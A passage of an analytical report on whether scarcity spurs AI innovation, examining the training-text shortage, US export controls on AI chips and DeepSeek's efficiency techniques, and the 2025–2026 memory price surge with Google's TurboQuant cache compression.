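Developers can also have one model write text for another. Villalobos and colleagues cite figures showing that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. That is plenty of text, but a model that trains on earlier models' output can lose the variety of human writing, and each further round can make this worse. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

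Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a model from the Llama 3.1 family rewrite each real document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, then trained a smaller model on the originals and the rewrites. This worked as well as having 1.48 times as much real text, but the gain had nearly stopped growing by the thirty-second rewrite. A better method kept each document whole and inserted explanations of how each part led to the next. It worked as well as having 1.80 times as much real text, and the gain showed less sign of levelling off.

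The Llama model had been trained on an enormous amount of human text, so the smaller model may have benefited indirectly from text beyond its own limited supply. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that this does not explain the whole gain, but they lacked the resources to test the method with a writing model trained only on the same limited text.

The next table converts these gains into time, assuming that developers' demand for text keeps growing 2.4-fold a year.

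| Method | Source | Equivalent increase in text | Growth in demand it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes instead of one | Muennighoff and colleagues | 3.7-fold | 18 months |
| Unlimited passes | Muennighoff and colleagues | 16-fold | 38 months |
| Weight decay and ensembling, with unlimited compute | Kim and colleagues (2025) | 5.17-fold | 23 months |
| Rewriting documents | Kim and colleagues (2026) | 1.48-fold | 5 months |
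| Inserting explanations | Kim and colleagues (2026) | 1.80-fold | 8 months |

Multiplying the rows together would not be valid, because both studies by Kim and colleagues compare their methods with training that already repeats the text. If the gains hold at full scale, developers could postpone the shortage by several years, but it would eventually arrive if they kept needing 2.4 times as much text every year.

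### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for new text. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a coding task with tests, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. The developer needs problems and a way to check answers, but nobody has to write out the solutions. Models trained this way also learn to reason at length before they answer, so a developer can improve the answers by using more compute when the model runs.

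OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known model of this kind, in September 2024. The company reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult maths exam for American school pupils, compared with 12% for its older model GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to AI chips, released R1 and described its training method. Reinforcement learning alone raised an experimental version's score on the same exam from 15.6% to 71%.

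Both results came from models that had already been pretrained. Reinforcement learning added a way to improve such models but did not remove the need for text.

### Which research began before the shortage

Researchers began to expect a shortage of text around 2022, when Villalobos and colleagues published their first forecast and the blogger nostalgebraist made a similar argument. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall scaling. Work that began before 2022 is therefore too early to count as a response to the expected shortage.

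The expected shortage of training text led researchers to return to known methods and refine them. Muennighoff and colleagues cited the forecast of a shortage as a reason for their experiments, and Kim and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that compute was growing faster than text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the same reason for studying repetition in a different type of language model. Repeated passes over the same data had long been standard elsewhere in machine learning, and the language model Galactica had used 4.25 passes in 2022. Ensembling goes back at least to 2000.

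The evidence that data scarcity led researchers to develop synthetic text is mixed. Kim and colleagues (2026) say that most earlier work aimed to produce text of higher quality or closer to the tasks users cared about. Scarcity gave researchers another reason to pursue a method they already found useful.

Reinforcement learning fits the induced-innovation hypothesis least well. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself in 2017, before running out of text was a concern. OpenAI presented o1 mainly as an advance in reasoning, though it noted that the limits on reinforcement learning differ from those on pretraining. DeepSeek wanted to know whether a model could learn to reason without human demonstrations, which are scarce but differ from web text.

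Companies' published motives may be incomplete, since they have little reason to advertise a shortage. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because there was only one internet. People inside the leading companies were probably thinking about the shortage of text while they developed reasoning models. That makes it plausible that scarcity increased their investment in these models, but not that it gave them the idea.

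### Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Progress on two measures of AI capability sped up as text became scarcer. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon also accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

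Epoch AI says that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, although it dates from April 2024, five months before o1 came out. The best score in its data rose only from 126.2 to 127.6 between March 2023 and April 2024, but the best model without reasoning training reached 134.3 by October 2024. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from ordinary models improving quickly after a slow year. Each of these scores is uncertain by several points, so the exact date of the change is not reliable.

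DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because the company built V3 and R1 on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1, and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. Record-setting models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, so the 6.6-point difference equals about 13 months of progress at that rate.

A single jump of that size would have sustained the trend for only about a year. But Epoch AI also found that reasoning models kept improving two to three times as fast as others. The last model without reasoning training to hold the record was GPT-4.5, in February 2025. By June 2026 the best score had reached 162.5. If models without reasoning training had continued from GPT-4.5's score at 6 points a year, they would have reached only about 145 by then.

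Reinforcement learning probably explains only part of the gap, because developers also spent more on compute and improved their other methods. Nobody knows how good models without reasoning training would have become if developers had kept working on them.

The index probably favours reinforcement learning, because benchmark questions usually have answers that a program can check. A model could therefore improve quickly on the index but much more slowly at work whose quality is hard to judge. In a related objection, the forum post *General capability* points out that researchers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do, and compares the index to IQ, where a 15-point gain need not mean the same thing at different levels.

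### Whether scarcity produced the replacement

Forethought judged in 2026 that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Nobody can measure how much faster progress would have been, but the judgement fits the evidence on pretraining, where more text lowers the loss and repeated text helps less than new text. If the judgement is right, a shortage can slow progress even when the overall trend stays steady.

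On the rival reading, reinforcement learning would have arrived at about the same time even with unlimited text, because researchers had worked on it for years and a model that can reason about maths and code is valuable however much text there is. The timing test supports this reading of why the technique was invented, but the reading is less convincing about how fast developers adopted it. According to Redwood Research, weaker gains from pretraining moved developers towards reinforcement learning. A shortage of good text is one likely cause of those weaker gains, so scarcity probably sped up the adoption of a technique that was nearly ready.

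Reinforcement learning can replace more of the missing text if what models learn from it carries over to other tasks. Forethought thinks this transfer has been limited so far. If so, automating AI research might require developers to build data for most parts of a researcher's job, including those such as research taste, for which little data exists. Developers already pay bankers and other experts, which suggests that they face the same problem in other professions. They have replaced some of the scarce text with skilled people's time, which is also scarce.

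Forethought argues that developers have so far raised data quality mainly by extracting what people already know or have built. This approach works only until the data matches the best human work, after which AI systems will have to create better examples themselves. That is harder but still possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown rather than a halt.

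Forethought's optimism depends partly on the hope that AI systems will discover ways to learn from far less data. Today's models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in over a lifetime. More efficient learning is therefore possible, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the method by a given date. Forethought is also unsure how much the data efficiency of training from scratch has improved over time.

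Better data may also explain some of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms. Forethought considers it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large part of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. If so, a bottom-up forecast that treats data and algorithms as separate drivers would expect algorithmic progress to make up for a data shortage, even though the shortage would slow that progress too.

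## AI chips in China

American export controls on AI chips, in force since October 2022, have left Chinese developers with fewer or slower chips than their American competitors. DeepSeek has still produced models close to the best American ones, and some commentators attribute this to the shortage. Judging that claim requires knowing how severe the shortage was and when it began.

### What the controls left on sale

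The first rules banned chips that exceeded limits on both total processing power and the speed of the links between chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Gregory Allen's report for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, kept selling in China. American officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017, because designing a new one to fit the rules would normally take years. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on its A100 chips to slow their links, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800. It followed the A800 with the H800, a slightly redesigned version of the newer H100.

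Officials understood the problem by December 2022 but did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the twelve months before the ban, including some chips rarely used for AI. The news site The Information found effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling at the time, which suggests that the shadow price of a banned chip was not far above the price of a legal one. By early 2024 smugglers were bringing in H100s on a large scale. The serious shortage therefore began about a year after the first controls.

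BIS, the US Department of Commerce bureau that writes the export controls, tightened them in October 2023. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but has somewhat more memory. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, and on more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. It allowed sales of the much more capable H200 about half a year later, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

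Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China began slowly. From January 2026 the United States reviewed each application separately. Its conditions included independent testing, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. By May it had approved about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived because the firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

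On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced, without explanation, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H20 and H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

The Chinese government caused part of the 2026 chip shortage itself by holding back imports of the H200 to push companies towards domestic chips, even though those companies need more computing power. This policy works through the market-size effect, because every company that cannot get an H200 is a possible customer for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Chinese toolmakers gained customers in much the same way from the American export rule of 2007.

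### How DeepSeek-V3 saves computing power

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model whose final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. At $2 an hour, that run cost about $5.6 million, excluding the hundreds of experiments before it. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 and trained on a similar amount of text, took about 31 million chip-hours on H100s. V3 beat it on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek relied on four main techniques.

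Mixture of experts reduces the amount of arithmetic a model needs. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 splits most of its parameters into small networks called experts, with 256 in a typical layer. A router, also a small trained network, scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, while one further expert processes every token. Because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, training it took about 5.5% as much arithmetic as training a dense model of the same size would. The reduction is smaller relative to a dense model of equal quality, because a dense model of V3's size would be better than V3.

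Multi-head latent attention saves memory. When a model writes a reply, its attention mechanism looks back at all the earlier tokens, so the chip has to keep a record of each one. The record contains a key, which shows whether the token is relevant to a later one, and a value, which holds the information it passes on. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. An uncompressed record would therefore take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer. V3 compresses the token's internal representation h into a shorter list c, stores that, and recovers the keys k and values v from it:

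c = W_C × h

k = W_K × c

v = W_V × c

The three W's are matrices that the model learns in training. The list c has 512 numbers, and another 64 record the token's position, so V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the records for all 61 layers take about 7 gigabytes, compared with 400 gigabytes uncompressed. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Other developers had already reduced memory use by letting several heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1, which does this, would need about 52 gigabytes for the same text.

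Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. The H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and they take half the memory, but an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values. If a developer scales a long list of numbers to fit one very large entry, the small entries may round to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 numbers its own scale (for parameters, each block of 128 by 128), so an outlier affected only its own group. It also kept running totals at higher precision and left the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

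The fourth technique deals with slow links between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them in almost every layer, and DeepSeek found that communication between servers would take about as long as computation. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, divides the work into small batches and feeds them in from both ends of the model. One batch's data can then travel while the chip computes on another, which cuts the total time by nearly half compared with doing one after the other. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and sent each token to experts on no more than four servers.

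The table compares the H800 with the unrestricted H100 on the limit that each technique addresses, and gives an earlier version of the idea.

| Technique | What it saves | Is the H800 worse than the H100 here? | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No | Neural networks in 1991, large language models by 2021 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory | No | Heads that share keys and values, 2019 |
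| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory | No | Number formats from Nvidia, Arm and Intel, September 2022 |
| Overlapping communication with computation | Time lost to slow links | Yes | Standard practice in supercomputing for decades |

Only the overlap technique addresses a limit that the controls had made worse on each chip, the speed of its links to other chips. The links between H800s in the same server carry 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. The technique only partly matches this limit, because traffic between servers runs over a separate network that the controls had not slowed. Much of DeepSeek's work on communication would also have been worth doing with H100s.

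All four techniques also build on ideas from before October 2022, so the timing test suggests that scarcity at most encouraged DeepSeek to adopt and refine them. DeepSeek introduced the most original of the four, latent attention, in May 2024, late enough that the shortage could have prompted it. An H800 has as much memory as an H100, but a company that can't easily buy more chips has a reason to save every resource on the ones it owns, including memory.

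### Sparse attention, V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's later work reduced the computation needed to process long texts. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2-Exp, an experimental model released in September 2025, has a small component that scores the earlier tokens and passes only the 2,048 most relevant ones to the main attention mechanism. At the end of a 128,000-token text, those are 1.6% of the tokens. The component still scores every earlier token, but this takes much less arithmetic than ordinary attention. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it released the model.

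DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in April 2026, combines this kind of selection with further compression of the stored records. DeepSeek reported that, for a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much attention memory. American developers would also benefit from such savings, so the savings alone are weak evidence that a chip shortage prompted the work.

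A Chinese-made AI chip would be a more direct substitute for an Nvidia chip. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while using Ascend chips to run the model. DeepSeek later tested some of V4's communication software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. Huawei's chips are therefore a partial substitute, mainly for running finished models.

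The quality and number of China's AI chips depend on manufacturing. CSIS expected Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, to remain at the 7-nanometre generation of technology, or a flawed version of the next one, for many years because China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print smaller circuits. The head of ASML, the only company that makes these machines, said the export ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more optimistic, telling Xi Jinping in February 2025 that more than 2,000 companies were working towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

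### Chinese research after the controls

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a change in the direction of Chinese AI research. They counted preprints from 2022 to 2025 on six compute-saving topics. For each topic, they subtracted American contributions from Chinese ones and measured how the difference had changed since the quarter before the October 2022 controls. The difference moved in China's favour for model compression, inference optimisation (making finished models run more efficiently), methods that adjust only a few of a model's parameters, and models for small devices.

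This result is consistent with the first link in the chain, but it is hard to interpret because it is based on counts of papers. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 AI papers in a quarter, and 10% of them are about compression. If China's total then doubles and America's grows by a fifth, China will publish 80 more compression papers than the United States, even though neither country has changed its priorities. China's output of AI papers did grow much faster than America's in this period. The share of each country's AI papers that were about compression would have been a better test.

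The counts also begin only three quarters before the controls, too short a time to establish the earlier trend. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls, and cheaper ways to run and adapt language models became popular everywhere.

Jin and colleagues also studied forks, the copies developers make of code repositories on GitHub, in the weeks around four American policy announcements. Forks of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 per repository per week in the series they associate with China, and by 0.012 in the series they associate with the United States. The difference was largest around the controls that directly restricted access to advanced chips.

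They could not see where the developers were, so they classified forks by time of day, treating those up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" part of the day includes working hours in India and Europe and the morning in New York. It also covers 18 of the 24 hours, so that series probably started with more forks, and the same percentage increase would add more forks to it. These problems are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference by themselves, but they mean that the two numbers are not estimates for China and the United States.

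The choice of events is also a problem. One of the four was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidises chipmaking in America and doesn't ban sales to China. Another was the December 2024 rule, but DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks later, which gave developers another reason to copy language-model code. A fork is a copy of existing code, so even a perfect count of Chinese forks would measure adoption better than invention. Jin and colleagues describe their results as associations, and these cannot establish that the controls caused the shift or that the shift made up for missing chips.

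### Did scarcity help DeepSeek?

Nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be accelerating China's progress. "Scarcity fosters innovation," it concluded, because developers with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them efficiently. Chinese engineers could not build leading models by adding more advanced chips, so they looked for better training methods. Once China can make advanced chips itself, it will have efficient algorithms as well.

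CSIS accepts that Chinese firms concentrated on the kinds of efficiency that suited the H800, but thinks they would have pursued efficiency anyway. American developers were doing the same, and DeepSeek's gains were in line with the existing trend. For that trend, CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms and model designs had been tripling the performance from a given amount of compute every year. CSIS also notes that High-Flyer had worked hard on computing efficiency before the export controls. This point is weaker than it looks, because a trading firm mostly wants to cut delays, which is a different problem from training a large model on few chips. High-Flyer's experience still helps explain why DeepSeek had engineers who could write unusually efficient software.

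Acemoglu's theorem partly supports CSIS's view of American firms' incentives. CSIS quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that companies use efficiency gains to train smarter models. If so, they are like a company that can sell everything it produces, and chip-saving methods are worth more to them when they have more chips. American developers would then have had at least as much reason as DeepSeek to look for mixture-of-experts or 8-bit methods. This argument doesn't apply to overlapping communication with computation, because a company with faster links between its chips has less waiting time to remove.

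CSIS's second reply is that Brookings should have compared China's progress with what it would have been without the controls. Before October 2022, leading Chinese firms were already producing more AI patents than their American counterparts, publishing nearly as many highly cited papers and spending nearly as much on data centres. CSIS considers it entirely possible that China would have overtaken the United States by 2025 with free access to chips. Nobody can test this, but Brookings's claim that the controls sped China up assumes the opposite.

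DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." According to CSIS, he also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. If that is right, DeepSeek would have needed to become two to four times as efficient just to offset the restrictions. DeepSeek also suspended new registrations when R1 became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it more likely that the company did not have enough chips to serve its users.

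A third reply is that the controls moved chips from Chinese developers to others and barely changed the world total. Nvidia could sell every advanced chip that its manufacturer produced, so the chips kept out of China went to customers elsewhere, mostly in the United States. DeepSeek also published its methods, and American companies could apply them to far more chips. The Chinese case therefore doesn't show how a worldwide chip shortage would affect the best AI models.

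Brookings is probably right that the chip shortage influenced what Chinese engineers worked on, particularly communication between chips. CSIS has the stronger case on whether the shortage helped China overall, because new methods can be useful without making up for what a developer could have done with more hardware.

### Chips and knowledge from elsewhere

DeepSeek also had substantial hardware despite the "chip ban". By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s, a stock that only four other Chinese companies could match. Citing anonymous sources, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that High-Flyer and DeepSeek together had 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s, which have never been legal to sell to China. With 10,000 H800s, V3's final training run would have taken less than 12 days.

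Smuggling added to the supply. The Information spoke to people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals in China worth more than $100 million. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology, including servers full of Nvidia chips. In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues traced nearly 400 servers through Chinese corporate filings. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained chips from the later Blackwell generation, which the United States has not authorised for China. At the usual eight chips per server, these servers would hold only about 3,000 chips, but American officials believe the whole trade is worth billions of dollars.

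Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. BIS did not restrict this until 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Repeating V3's final training run on 750 H800s would take about five months.

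Distillation can reduce the computing power needed to train a model. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it gets some of the benefit of research and training that another company paid for. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs DeepSeek had done this with its models. CSIS finds the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often replied that they were ChatGPT when users asked. That reply is not conclusive, since a model could also learn it from the large amount of ChatGPT output on the web. If distillation did contribute much, part of DeepSeek's saving in computing power depended on American developers having plenty of chips.

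China has also bought more machines for making chips. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares exports affected by American controls with exports of other products and to other destinations. It uses monthly trade data for 32 categories of semiconductor products from January 2017 to August 2024.

| | Effect on exports to China |
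|---|---|
| American chips | −21% |
| American chipmaking equipment | no significant effect |
| Other countries' chips | no significant effect on average |
| Other countries' chipmaking equipment | +66.2% |
| of which from the EU | +139% |
| of which from Japan | +65% |

The increase in equipment from other countries, worth about $11.45 billion a year, appeared about eight months after the controls and persisted. Taiwan was the only exporter outside the United States whose sales of chips and equipment to China fell. Bonnet and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as China turning to other suppliers.

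The trade categories are broad, so the 21% fall understates the loss of AI chips, which are only part of what the United States sold. Some of the equipment was probably for older chips, which the controls did not cover and which China was subsidising anyway. Chinese firms may also have bought early because they expected tighter rules, especially after Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict some equipment in 2023. These purchases add new supply and could help Huawei produce more chips for years, but they don't show that scarcity led anyone to invent a substitute.

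### How far Chinese models lag

A forecaster also needs to know whether Chinese AI progress continued on its earlier trend. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models of early 2025 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, DeepSeek's V3 similarly falls between Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 and the best model without reasoning training from October 2024.

Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a similar figure of 4 to 8 months for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. At the frontier's pace since 2024, a 7-month lag is about 9 points on the index.

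Chinese models therefore improved at roughly the American pace, from a lower level. A forecaster who assumed in October 2022 that capability depends on chips alone would have expected slower progress. But this doesn't show how much innovation made up for missing chips, because China kept getting chips, both legally and illegally. Followers can also read published research, distil stronger models, and avoid approaches that failed for others, whether or not chips are scarce. Epoch AI's comparison starts after the first controls, so it cannot show whether the lag would have been shorter without them.

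The quality of a country's best model also doesn't show how many people can use it. A developer with few chips can concentrate them on one training run and release an impressive model, then struggle to serve customers or run as many experiments as its competitors. DeepSeek, for example, had trouble serving customers in 2025 and suspended registrations.

The steady lag is a poor guide to how China would cope with a stricter shortage. CSIS expects the controls to have their greatest effect as developers increase their computing power by another ten, a hundred or a thousand times, because stockpiles and efficient software will then meet a smaller share of their needs. The lag figures date from a period when Chinese companies could buy H800s for a year, import H20s for longer, and rent large numbers of advanced chips abroad. By late November 2026, Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments and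 the United States had restricted large-scale rental, so Chinese developers depended more on Huawei than at any time since the controls began.

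## Computer memory in 2025 and 2026

A worldwide shortage of computer memory began in late 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, DRAM, the working memory of nearly every computer and phone, cost at least five times as much as a year earlier. Any engineer could look up memory prices, whereas the AI chips that Chinese developers were short of had no clear market price. If high prices lead AI researchers to find substitutes, the effect should therefore be easiest to see in memory.

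### Why AI servers need so much memory

An AI chip can calculate only as fast as numbers reach it from memory. Chipmakers therefore surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that deliver data much faster than the ordinary modules elsewhere in the server. HBM holds the model's parameters and the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values that the attention mechanism uses for every earlier token. Without the cache, the model would have to recompute them for the whole conversation every time it produced a token.

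The parameters take up the same space however many people use the model, but every conversation needs its own cache:

cache size in bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 heads that store a key and a value for every token. Each key and each value is 128 numbers long. At 2 bytes per number, a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes about 10.5 gigabytes. Four H100 chips have 320 gigabytes of HBM, and the model's parameters take up about 141 gigabytes, which leaves room for at most 17 such conversations.

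AI agents make the problem worse because they carry code, documents and the results of earlier steps from one turn to the next. *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference* (Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the chipmaker AMD on conversations of hundreds of thousands of tokens, where the cache takes up most of the memory.

### The price rise

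Supply responds slowly because a new memory factory takes years to build, and existing factories use the same production capacity for HBM and ordinary DRAM. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned 87% of the industry's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the United Daily News's *North American Cloud Orders Lift Third-Quarter DRAM Revenue 24.5%*. These companies may also have chosen not to expand faster. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reported that suppliers were keeping to "disciplined output strategies" while cloud companies competed for their chips.

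The market research firm TrendForce did not foresee the shortage. Its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025), published that September, still forecast that prices would fall in the first half of 2026. By late October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) had raised the forecast price increase for the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%, less than half the actual rise. The table shows how much contract prices for conventional DRAM, which excludes HBM, rose each quarter.

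| Quarter | Earlier TrendForce forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 8–13% | 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 55–60% | 93–98% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 58–63% | about 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% | about 40% |

The first two of the later figures come from TrendForce, the second from its *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). The last two are less certain because they come from a news item, ITHome's *Strong AI Demand Tightens Memory Supply* (2026), which cites TrendForce but gives only round numbers. Together, the later figures imply a sevenfold rise in a year. Replacing the last two with TrendForce's own forecasts for those quarters gives a rise of five to six times.

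A second research firm tracked the price of a 64-gigabyte server memory module. The module cost $255 in the third quarter of 2025 and $450 in the fourth, according to TahawulTech's *Memory component price increase to continue in 2026* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Memory Prices Surge Up to 90 From Q4 2025* (2026) reported a price of over $900 in the first quarter of 2026 and predicted that it would probably pass $1,000 in the second.

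For the last quarter of 2026, TrendForce forecast a further rise of 10–15%. PC makers kept buying because they expected DRAM to stay scarce in 2027, and TrendForce thought supplies for PCs might even shrink that year, according to the United Daily News's *AI Server Demand Supports Fourth-Quarter Memory Prices*. Forecasts of when the shortage will end deserve some scepticism, since earlier forecasts were wrong by so much.

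Even these prices understate the scarcity. American cloud companies signed multi-year agreements that cap the prices they pay, and TrendForce expected such caps to cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases in the fourth quarter of 2026. Server makers still could not get all the memory they wanted. The value of an extra module to some buyers, its shadow price, was therefore higher than the contract price.

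### How TurboQuant compresses the cache

In March 2026, Google announced a compression method for the key-value cache. Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) wrote in *TurboQuant* that the method could store each number in 3 bits without losing accuracy and had reduced the cache's size at least sixfold.

The method relies on quantising, or rounding each number to one of a few permitted values. Models normally store a number in 16 bits, while 3 bits allow only eight values. A few very large numbers make such coarse rounding inaccurate, and the usual remedy is to give each small group of numbers its own scale, as DeepSeek did in 8-bit training. But the scales also take up memory, often 1 or 2 bits per number.

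Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, avoid most of this overhead in three steps:

1. Rotate each list of numbers at random, as if it were an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A rotation keeps the arrow's length but spreads large entries across the list. For example, one rotation turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). If the model rotates the query q in the same way as the key k, their product, which determines how much attention the token gets, stays the same: (Rq) · (Rk) = q · k.
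2. Round each entry to the nearest permitted value. After a random rotation, the entries follow almost the same bell curve whatever the original list was. The developer can therefore work out the best permitted values once and use them for every list, storing only the list's length as an extra number.
3. Correct the bias. Rounding shifts the products of queries and keys in a consistent direction, so one version of the method rounds with one bit fewer and uses the spare bit to record the sign of the remaining error, after another random transformation.

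Zandieh and colleagues prove that when a list of numbers whose squares sum to 1 is stored with b bits per number, the average squared error from rounding is at most about 2.7 / 4^b. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below 1 / 4^b for every list. Each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter, so even a perfect method could save only about 0.7 bits per number at the same guaranteed error. A specialised method might exploit patterns in real caches, but researchers cannot repeat the reduction from 16 bits to 3 many times.

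The paper's experiments support a sixfold saving less strongly than the announcement does. On LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.06 both with the full cache and at 3.5 bits, a compression of about 4.6 times. At 2.5 bits, or 6.4 times, its score fell slightly to 49.44. Google's sixfold figure comes from a simpler test, in which the model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. Google also reported that the method computed attention scores up to eight times faster, but the comparison was with 32-bit numbers, which are twice the usual size.

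### Tests outside Google

Both models in the paper's LongBench tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer. *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques at the software company Red Hat, tested the method on four models ranging from 30 billion to more than 200 billion parameters. With 3-bit storage, scores on difficult maths and coding tests fell by up to 20 points. A 4-bit version lost 1 to 4 points on most tests and fitted up to 3.4 times as much cache into the same memory.

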